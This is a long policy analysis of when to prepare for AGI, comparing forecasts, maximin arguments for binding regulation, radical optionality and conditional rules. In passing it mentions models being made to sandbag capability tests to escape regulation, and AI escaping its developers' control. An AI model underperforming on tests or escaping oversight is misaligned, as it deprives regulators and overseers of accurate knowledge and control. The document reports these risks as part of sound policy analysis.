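If the early chance should guide planning, forecasters might do better to publish the early date first. Colbourn (2022), in *AGI x-risk timelines*, proposed that they lead with the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and that people treat that year as the deadline for being prepared. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.) He thought a 10% chance within ten years should already count as "crunch time". He adapted an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, imagining that astronomers saw a 10% chance that an object heading for Earth was an alien spacecraft. He thought people would not plan around the date by which aliens had a 50% chance of arriving.

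The principle behind the proposal is sound, and people use it whenever lateness is expensive. A traveller who must not miss a flight leaves more time than the journey usually takes. How much more depends on the costs. Suppose each year of being ready too early costs *E*, and each year of being late costs *K*. If a government moves its deadline a year later, it saves about *E* if AGI has still not arrived and loses about *K* if it has. The best deadline is the date at which the two balance:

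(1 − *F*) × *E* = *F* × *K*, which gives *F* = *E*/(*E* + *K*)

Here *F* is the chance that AGI has arrived by the deadline.

| Cost of a year late compared with a year early | Best deadline |
|---|---|
| The same | The year of 50% probability (the median) |
| 9 times as much | The year of 10% probability |
| 99 times as much | The year of 1% probability |

The median is therefore the right deadline only for someone who thinks that being a year late is no worse than being a year early. Choosing the 10% year instead implies that being late is nine times as bad. Colbourn believes that AGI threatens all known sentient life, and anyone who believes that should probably think being late is far more than nine times as bad, so on his view even the 10% year may be too late.

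The replies to his post raised a problem with the evidence. Colbourn wrote that a broad consensus was forming around a 10% chance within ten years, and cited Karnofsky's estimate of more than 10% within 14 years. Stefan Schubert objected that this estimate covered 14 years rather than ten, and that one person's estimate does not show wide agreement. Colbourn accepted that Karnofsky's figure might mean only 6% or 7% within ten years, but said the difference would hardly change what he did. A researcher then reported that a 2019 expert survey had put the chance at about 8% by 2032. Schubert was right about the consensus, but Colbourn was right that a policy justified at 10% will usually still be justified at 7%. This also suggests that the exact threshold matters less than Colbourn's title implied.

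In January 2026 he published a new version, *AI Risk timelines* (2026), which said that the 10% year had arrived. The deadline was now for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI, whereas in 2022 it had been for solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. A deadline less than a year away can show that the world is already exposed to a serious risk, but it is of little use for planning an institution that takes five years to build.

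The 10% year is also a poor choice for a headline, because if the forecast is well calibrated, that year will pass without AGI nine times out of ten. Ord remarks that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, so the public would probably judge such forecasts to be failures. He suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Giving both dates keeps the warning and makes it harder to mistake for a prediction. Ord also rejects the scientific habit of staying silent until the evidence is strong, because policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists when the stakes are this high.

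### Tokson's case for binding rules

Ord's argument supports preparation but leaves open what kind. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues for binding rules at once. He was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are too unreliable to justify restrictions. Tokson imagines a government agency whose scientists report that a new technology could do enormous harm to the population. The scientists can't say how likely the harm is, but most researchers in the field think the technology is remarkably dangerous. Tokson thinks it would be absurd for the agency to do nothing until someone produced an exact figure.

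His argument uses the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either get $100 or are shot, and with option B, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, under maximin you should choose B. If you knew that A would almost certainly get you the $100, A might be the better choice, so maximin is most attractive when you can't estimate the probabilities.

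Tokson applies the rule to AI. He argues that nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe precisely, but that experts consider it substantial. He cites a survey in which, by his account, most experts put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. He concludes that officials should choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome, which he takes to be meaningful regulation. He explicitly prefers this to a flexible wait-and-see policy, and he called California's SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

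Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, make this argument more fully and go further than SB 1047. They want officials to oversee AI at every stage from design to release, and suggest that companies might need a licence before developing a new system or using one in a new setting. As an example of an error that a regulator might want to catch early, they cite a training run in which OpenAI accidentally reversed a sign and rewarded a model for the answers people liked least.

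One objection to a cautious policy is that it could sacrifice enormous benefits. Arbel and colleagues reply that regulation need not be a ban, and that many of AI's benefits also bring harms, as when economic growth comes from replacing workers. They also think avoiding extinction can be worth giving up very large gains, because human life is already valuable and people will keep inventing things without superhuman AI. Later generations could still choose to speed up AI development. If a deadly pandemic or an asteroid threatened humanity and AI could help, the government could relax the rules until the danger passed.

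This last reply is the weakest, because AI research has a lead time too. If licensing had slowed the field for ten years, a government that lifted the rules during a pandemic could not make up the missing research in a month. Arbel and colleagues mention the problem in a footnote, answering that a small gain in readiness for uncertain threats cannot justify having no AI regulation at all. That is a reasonable case for some regulation, but it doesn't show that a licensing system would be worth the lost readiness.

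The probability of early arrival also matters much less under maximin than in Ord's argument. Once a catastrophe is plausible enough to take seriously, maximin gives the same result whether the chance is 2% or 40%. This helps anyone who distrusts forecasts of AGI, but maximin alone doesn't determine when to regulate. Tokson still needs the claims that institutions are slow and that warnings come late to argue for regulating now.

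### Whether binding rules avoid the worst outcome

Arbel and colleagues cite Sunstein in support of maximin, but Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He accepts it only under certain conditions, one of which is that officials can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

In his 2024 article, Sunstein borrows three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face an outcome under the other option that is close to unacceptable. The possibility of extinction meets the third condition. The second is much harder to meet, since Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He adds that earlier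 writers used the same reasoning against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly out of date. A society facing many possible catastrophes, he notes, could also ruin itself by paying to eliminate each one.

Tokson's own evidence weakens the condition about probabilities. He argues that experts can use past events to roughly estimate the risk, and he relies on their figure of 10%. If that figure is reliable enough to show that the danger is serious, officials can probably also weigh it against the benefits. They would then have less need for a rule designed for people who know nothing about the odds.

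Winter and Bullock raise two deeper objections. First, they doubt that restricting AI in liberal democracies would lower the long-run chance of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Second, they think AI might prevent catastrophes, for example by stopping a pandemic or helping to avert a nuclear war. AI could also help indirectly, by making societies richer and so more able to protect themselves.

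Both objections affect what maximin recommends, because they change the worst outcome under binding rules.

| Policy | Worst outcome if only AI built at home could cause a catastrophe | Worst outcome if foreign AI and other dangers count too |
|---|---|---|
| No binding rules | Extinction | Extinction |
| Binding rules at home | Lost benefits | Extinction |

Maximin clearly favours binding rules in the middle column, but it gives no reason to prefer either policy in the last column, where the worst outcomes are equally bad. Supporters of binding rules can reply that the rules would make extinction less likely, and they may be right. American rules might slow dangerous research abroad if foreign companies copy American methods, and Arbel and colleagues want international regulation as well. But this reply relies on probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

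Winter and Bullock's alternative has its own weakness. They admit that nobody can yet show whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and rely instead on the observation that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. Sunstein's article describes how the economist John Maynard Keynes ridiculed this habit of treating the past as a better guide to the future than it has ever been. No society could have a record of being wiped out by a technology, so a good record so far is weak evidence about that danger.

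Sunstein himself thinks strong measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He would ask how much worse the worst outcome is without the precaution, and how much society loses by taking it. Society could lose a great deal under a licensing system for all new AI, so Tokson needs evidence that the system would make a catastrophe substantially less likely even while other countries kept developing AI.

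## Building capacity now and holding back restrictions

A government could accept that AGI may arrive early and that institutions take years to build, and still reject the binding rules that Tokson wants. It would hire experts, collect information and learn to test models now, and would restrict AI companies only if later evidence showed that restrictions were needed. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, call this strategy radical optionality. They think a government doesn't yet have to choose between security and innovation, because many measures would make AI safer without slowing its development.

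### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock assume that there is a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, that institutions are slow, and that some oversight will eventually be needed. They also assume that nobody can say with confidence what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.

Tokson sees much the same uncertainty as a reason to restrict AI, but Winter and Bullock expect detailed restrictions on a poorly understood technology to be badly targeted. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has turned out better. Two cases can't show how often early rules fail, but they are consistent with what Leicht found in the history of the EU's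 AI Act.

Winter and Bullock accept that binding rules may be necessary if transformative AI is close and serious dangers are appearing. If progress in AI levels off, they expect most of their measures to prove redundant. In the earlier calculation of when a restrictive rule is worth passing, *q* was the chance that the rule would suit the AI it governed. Radical optionality amounts to spending money now so that *q* is higher when the government has to write the rule.

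### The measures

Transparency rules require AI companies to publish information, so that academics, campaigners and competitors can check it. Under reporting rules, companies send information to a government agency in confidence, so it can include trade secrets and details that might help an attacker. Winter and Bullock want both. They think state governments generally can't keep sensitive reports safe or make much use of them, so the federal government should handle reporting. State laws such as SB 53 can stand in for a federal transparency law until Congress passes one.

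The Biden administration proposed requiring developers of the most advanced AI systems to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, a federal agency, about their internal safety tests and their protection against theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected because the administration had relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Even a very light requirement may therefore not last until it is needed if it depends on one president's order.

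Someone has to check what companies report. Like Ball, Winter and Bullock want auditors to judge whether a company follows its own safety plan. They also want auditors to judge whether the plan is good enough. An auditor who can find a plan inadequate is close to setting a safety standard, which is the kind of rule Winter and Bullock want to postpone.

Employees may know of dangers that no report mentions. California protects workers who report a breach of the law, and SB 53 adds protection for warnings about catastrophic risks, but only for staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks. But Winter and Bullock note that a company could probably have released a model as capable as Mythos to the public without warning and broken no law, even though the release might have caused great harm. They support a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect people who tell a suitable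 federal agency about a "substantial and specific" danger.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small US government body, tests AI models. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish it in law with more money and a wider remit, and want governments to subsidise independent testers too. Officials would learn about current models from regular testing and get practice before they face more dangerous ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration have all called for more testing, but when Winter and Bullock were writing, a Senate bill to create a federal testing programme had no serious chance of passing.

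Laws on the most advanced models also have to define them. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold that made sense when the legislature passed the bill in the summer of 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. That figure leaves out earlier research, but it was far below California's threshold, which the legislature would have needed a new bill to change. Winter and Bullock would let an agency write and update the definition.

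An agency with this power could also widen a law's reach without a vote in the legislature. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups that they would stay exempt. Winter and Bullock accept that flexible definitions weaken democratic control, and would limit the agency's discretion and keep it answerable to elected officials. An agency can also adjust only what the statute allows. EU officials can decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk, but the AI Act requires them to regulate models instead of companies. As a result, a developer that modifies a model often can't tell whether the law will treat the modified version as a new model, with the duties that brings.

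Protecting AI models against theft also keeps open the option of delaying their release. A trained model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If testers find a dangerous ability before release, the company can hold the model back until safeguards are ready, but this achieves much less if a foreign state has already copied the weights. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts.

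They consider hiring the most important measure, and say governments should employ more experts than current rules require so that some are free to help in an emergency. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, notes that Meta has offered AI researchers pay packages worth over a billion dollars. Governments can't match that pay, but they could hire faster, and the US government could keep a reserve corps of private-sector experts to call on in a crisis. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much money as CAISI. In a podcast discussion of the essay, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) considered the danger that Europe's precautionary approach will produce rules without the experts to enforce them.

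The value of keeping options open also counts against banning regulation. In its original form, the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock thought Congress was unlikely to reverse the ban or replace the state laws soon, because only 27 bills became federal law in 2023. They think Congress should override state laws only after deciding what federal policy on the same subject should be. People who oppose early rules because they worry about path dependence have the same reason to oppose an early and lasting ban on rules.

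### What a 5% chance of helping would justify

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of some good effect on the most important invention in history would justify its cost a thousand times over.

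Suppose a testing programme costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of success. It breaks even if success is worth $20 billion, which is small compared with a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the programme could easily be worth funding. Success would have to be worth $20 trillion for the programme to repay its cost a thousand times over. Winter and Bullock do not estimate how much any particular measure would help, so the claim of a thousandfold return remains unsupported.

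The programme's chance of success also depends on the chance of early AGI. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving while the programme is useful, and the programme then has a 25% chance of helping, its overall chance of success is 5%. If the chance of arrival is only 2%, the overall chance falls to 0.5%, and success must be worth $200 billion for the programme to break even. A sceptic who gives early arrival a low but real probability could still find the programme worthwhile.

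The main risk is making the transition to advanced AI worse, not wasting money, because high stakes magnify mistakes as much as successes. If a measure has a 5% chance of improving the transition and a 6% chance of making it worse by the same amount, it should be expected to do more harm than good, however cheap it is. Winter and Bullock therefore limit their argument to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. Their case depends much less on the 5% than on their claim that the measures would barely slow innovation. That claim is convincing for hiring, but less so for audits, which they admit would burden companies more than reporting does.

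Political capital is also more limited than money. A legislature that passes 27 laws in a year can't pass every proposal, and a campaign for whistleblower protection uses time and goodwill that its supporters may need for something else.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature could pass a conditional, or if-then, rule now that would restrict no one until AI met a condition stated in the law. For example, a statute might require official approval for new models once any model can complete an AI research project without human help. If AGI turned out to be decades away, the rule would stay dormant and cost companies little. People who expect a distant date should therefore have little reason to oppose it, and those who fear an early one would have a law ready. Winter and Bullock include such rules among their options for flexible regulation.

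Leicht thinks conditional rules look "elegant on a whiteboard" but would work very badly in practice. He doubts that anyone can measure AI well enough to write the condition. Companies can't predict when a law will apply to them if it leaves the decision to a panel of experts, and they can manipulate the results if it names specific tests. A developer could train its model for those tests, or make it do badly on purpose (sandbagging), so that a highly capable system stays outside the law.

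The condition also has to be met early enough. If companies and officials need 18 months to prepare once a rule applies, the law must name an ability that AI will reach at least 18 months before AI becomes dangerous. Leicht warns that a small gain could suddenly let AI speed up its own development, so this lead time is hard to guarantee. Legislators could set a lower threshold to be safe, but the rule would then take effect sooner and become more like an ordinary restriction.

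Leicht also thinks legislators would get little credit for conditional rules. Politicians who regulate AI want to show voters that they have dealt with a worry, which is hard to do with a law that has no effect until its condition is met. He thinks such laws suit subjects that few voters follow, and AI is no longer one of those. This seems a smaller problem than measurement, because a conditional rule might also win votes from sceptical colleagues who would block an immediate one. Better tests would make reliable conditions easier to write, so a government that wants conditional rules has another reason to fund a testing body first.

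Leicht doubts that legislators could avoid the problem by writing rules that suit any kind of AI, apart from the transparency measures he already supports. He argues that even a broad law making companies liable for harm depends on the technology, because assigning responsibility is much easier for ordinary products than for AI agents that act on their own.

### Institutional reform and resilience

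Radical optionality mainly prepares the state to oversee AI companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on changing the rest of society. They wrote the essay to announce STABL, a nonprofit that will study how institutions can adapt to AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They say many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and they disagree with that view. They also disagree with those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

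Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic, but think we should then ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by testing drugs partly in computer simulations. The same reasoning applies to the premise that competent public institutions take years to build. If a government could build them in three years instead of six, it would be more likely to be ready if AGI arrived early, whichever forecast is right.

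Kapoor and colleagues also want early warning of AI that automates AI research. Most tests of this use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the team sees a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. In the team's first open-ended research tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly with newer models, which is necessary because such results can go out of date within months.

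They call resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Kapoor and Narayanan had explained the idea earlier in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, and repaired software faster. Nobody solved the problem by restricting access to computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders came to rely on them. For a time during this change, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

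Kapoor and Narayanan propose preparing for attacks that use AI by helping schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies find and fix their weaknesses. They also propose guarding against biological attacks by improving the screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking who has access to dangerous materials. Much of this is worth doing no matter when AGI arrives, because hospitals face ordinary hackers too.

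Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience partly because they expect restrictions to fail. Governments could enforce limits on nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach for longer, a government would have to restrict open models, then access to the companies' own models, and might end up controlling what researchers can publish. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out strong measures, but they demand a better justification when a measure acts on predicted harm, burdens companies for what criminals might do, or bypasses normal democratic procedures.

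A delay of a few months could still be very valuable. If a hospital needs three months to repair its software, delaying the release of a model with dangerous hacking abilities by three months might prevent much of the damage. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such delays can help defenders. They expect society to change slowly, but they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so serious misuse could come early even if the economic effects come late.

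Resilience also takes time to build. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that the US government has done little so far, because the work requires many agencies to cooperate and because decades of added procedure have weakened the state's ability to act. It is less clear how resilience would help against a highly capable AI that its own developer could not control, because software repairs and laboratory screening protect against kinds of attack that people already understand.

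### If powerful AI is one or two years away

Building capacity first may take too long. Shakeel Hashim made this criticism of Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in an early 2026 Transformer article, *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Amodei thought "powerful AI" might be one or two years away and warned of dangers including superintelligent AI escaping human control. Yet he wanted to begin with transparency laws such as SB 53, which would give legislators the evidence to write binding rules later. Hashim pointed out that California passed SB 53 almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. He saw no reason to expect stricter laws in less than a year when a fairly light one had taken that long.

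California took about 19 months to get from the text of SB 1047, which appeared in February 2024, to SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risk. That is a fairer measure than the three years from ChatGPT's release to SB 53, because drafting didn't begin when ChatGPT was released. But even 19 months is most of the time that Amodei thought might remain, and Congress still had no comparable law.

How much the delay matters depends on the forecast. Suppose Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, learns from it and has binding rules in force by early 2031. On Ord's figures, transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving before those rules take effect. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord reported in March 2026, AI as good as top human experts had a better than even chance of arriving by early 2031. Someone with Ord's forecast might accept the risk in return for better rules, but it would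 be unwise for someone with Kokotajlo's to rely on such a slow sequence, and even more unwise for someone who expects powerful AI within two years.

Winter and Bullock have a partial answer. They would accept binding rules sooner if dangerous AI became imminent, and officials who already had staff and information could write those rules faster. They also tell supporters of strict rules to back the pair's smaller measures in the meantime, because they see no realistic chance that countries will soon agree to ban frontier AI development. Their advice only works if winning small measures doesn't make large ones harder to win. Hashim, by contrast, feared that Amodei's mild proposals made it easy to dismiss Amodei's warnings as hype.

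Some people in the industry now ask for more than transparency. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that US legislation had largely stalled but might move once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

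### The fear of premature use

Libertarians worry that a government able to regulate AI will do so too soon. Bullock compares this to giving officials a hammer and promising that they won't start imagining nails. He says he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers, or that everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate.

A prepared government could pass more rules without passing more bad ones. Let *r* be the chance that it passes a restrictive rule and *q*, as before, the chance that the rule fits. The chance that it passes a bad rule is then *r*(1 − *q*). The figures below are invented.

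| Government | Passes a rule (*r*) | Rule fits (*q*) | Chance of a good rule | Chance of a bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 30% | 20% | 6% | 24% |
| Prepared, with much better judgement | 60% | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Prepared, with slightly better judgement | 60% | 40% | 24% | 36% |

If preparation makes a government twice as likely to regulate but halves the share of its rules that are bad, bad rules become no more common. If expertise helps only a little, libertarians are right that preparation brings more bad rules, though it also brings more good ones. The objection therefore depends on whether expert staff improve a government's judgement enough to offset its greater readiness to act. Winter and Bullock cite legal scholarship to show that agencies decide better with better information, but they don't estimate how much more often a prepared government would regulate.

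Winter and Bullock are more worried about governments using their powers against political enemies, so they decided not to recommend wider emergency powers. Their example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. They thought the government appeared to be punishing the company for lawful positions it had taken in a contract negotiation, by abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. But the government might need those same powers in a real emergency, for example to make a company change a dangerous model.

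Their main safeguard against overzealous agencies is restraint by Congress and the White House, but in this dispute the pressure came from the executive branch itself. The dispute is also a problem for libertarians, because the government was using powers it already had, and refusing to hire model testers would not have stopped it. As a further safeguard, Winter and Bullock suggest a law that would forbid officials to use AI systems that are too willing to carry out illegal orders.

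A reader of Bullock's article thought political control might prevent agencies from building expertise. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commission regulates much of the technology industry, and the reader expected the ruling to make it very difficult to build the expert staff that radical optionality requires.

Another reader thought the harder problem was deciding when to use the new powers. Winter and Bullock would have governments act once it is clear that only regulation can deal with an intolerable risk, but people who disagree about AI's dangers will also disagree about when that is clear. A prepared government might keep waiting for more evidence until it was too late. A conditional rule would settle this in advance if someone could write a reliable condition. Without such a rule, officials would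 still have to decide under pressure, although they would know much more about the models than the officials who had to deal with Mythos.

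## How much probability forecasters give to the next ten years

The argument for preparing early starts with the claim that even people who expect AGI late give it a real chance of arriving within about ten years. The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events.

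### What the expert panel's answers imply

The panel last gave dates for AGI in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that outperformed nearly every scientist and programmer but negotiated poorly could fail this test.

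The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave about an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median arrival year of 2047. The probabilities for each date assume that AGI arrives this century, so they have to be multiplied by 80% to give the overall chance.

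| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, somewhat later than the headline year of 2050, but experts still give it about a one in five chance of arriving within 13 years.

To get a figure for ten years, we have to assume a shape for the forecast between today and 2039. A common choice is a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. It gives no probability to the past and has a long tail of late dates, like most published forecasts of AGI. Counting from 2026, the experts' median wait is 24 years, and the 25% and 75% points are 13 and 39 years away. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then roughly

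*F(t)* = 0.8 × Φ((ln *t* − ln 24)/*σ*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and *σ* measures how widely the dates are spread. The 25% and 75% points of a bell curve are 1.35 standard deviations apart, so *σ* is (ln 39 − ln 13)/1.35, or about 0.81. The curve gives about a 2% chance of AGI within five years and 11% within ten.

These two numbers are illustrative, since the panel never gave them. Fitting the curve only to the 25% and 50% points raises them to about 3% and 13%. Spreading the 20% evenly over the years to 2039, without a curve, gives a ten-year chance of about 15%. The ten-year figure therefore doesn't depend much on the method, and it is close to the 10% that Karnofsky gave transformative AI over twenty years in 2016. The five-year figure is much less certain, because the experts' answers don't describe the years before 2039.

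Multiplying the medians of two separate answers also gives only an approximate result, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving this century. In the same order, they give it a 40%, 10% and 20% chance of arriving within ten years if it arrives this century. The medians, 80% and 20%, multiply to 16%. But the experts' individual overall chances for ten years are 20%, 8% and 19%, which have a median of 19%.

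The panelists were also predicting each other's opinions, because the institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Experts may take years to agree on that. A panelist who expects AGI in 2034 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2038 should answer 2038. The panel's dates are therefore probably somewhat later than the dates when its members expect AGI itself to arrive.

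The same survey contains a higher figure for AI's effect on society. It used a scale by Nate Silver, an American statistician, that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10, or 35% for an effect at least as great as agriculture's. Superforecasters' figures add up to about 32%. Karnofsky defined transformative AI by much the same comparison, so the panel gives it about one chance in three of arriving by 2040. This figure is higher than the one for AGI partly because it is an average and the AGI figure is a median. But AI could also transform society without outperforming professionals in every desk job, and legislators have at least as much reason to care about that transformation as about AGI.

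### How much the wording matters

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform people at every task. AI Impacts also asked about the full automation of labour, defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers gave that a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

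The median answers to the two questions are 69 years apart, which is hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Perhaps people asked about tasks think of a list of separate problems, while people asked about occupations picture a robot surgeon or a machine running a primary school. Whatever the reason, the researchers did not have a settled date in mind before they answered.

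Whether the claim about early arrival holds depends on which of the survey's questions we use. If we interpolate between the 10% and 50% dates, answers to the question about tasks imply roughly a 30% chance by 2036, while answers to the question about occupations imply slightly less than 10%. A supporter of regulation can therefore cite the first figure and an opponent the second, though both come from the same survey.

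Tom Adamczewski's 2024 re-analysis for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines answers to the questions about tasks and occupations, whereas earlier summaries showed only the answers about tasks. It also shows the range covered by the middle half of respondents. Combining the answers is better than choosing the more convenient one, though an average of two inconsistent answers may not be anyone's considered view. For laws on catastrophic risk, the question about tasks seems more relevant, because AI could do great harm without being able to replace every occupation.

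AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It gave some respondents a year and asked for a probability, and gave others a probability and asked for a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a different mistake with one of LEAP's early questions. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and then reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may see almost no chance that it will be the most common choice. Readers pointed this out in the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected both the post and the report. For the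 AGI question in the eighth survey, the institute asked directly for a probability, so those answers do not have this problem.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The review warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about when it would happen, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers have better evidence because they see unreleased models, but they have also chosen to work where people believe in rapid progress. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk gave a median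 date for AGI of 2033, 17 years earlier than the date LEAP's experts gave that spring. Since many people enter that field because they expect AGI soon, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Higher and lower estimates

Ord's forecast is much higher than the panel's. His one in five chance of transformative AI within five years and his median of 2038 together imply a little over 40% within ten years. He uses a different threshold, but that probably explains only part of the fourfold difference. He also gives a lot of weight to experts who expect AI soon.

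Forethought cites Ege Erdil as an example of a late forecaster. His median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, but a median alone does not give a chance for the next ten years. In the discussion Patel recorded, Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029. One of the best-known sceptics of early dates therefore thought a very dramatic form of early arrival was possible within three years.

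Ord also compares forecasts that Erdil, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra made in 2023 of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast for anyone to adopt.

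Averaging experts' forecasts usually gives early AGI a higher probability than the median expert does. Suppose nine experts give AGI a 5% chance within ten years and a tenth gives it 60%. The median is 5%, but the average is 10.5%. A government that can't tell which of the ten understands AI best should use something closer to the average, because the median would be 5% whatever the tenth expert predicted.

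Some forecasters have put the chance of early AGI close to zero. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists tried to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that this would happen by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050. Five AI specialists gave a 9% chance by 2030, though five people are too few to represent a profession. A legislator relying on the superforecasters' figures could reasonably have decided that preparing for AGI to arrive before 2030 was a poor use of time.

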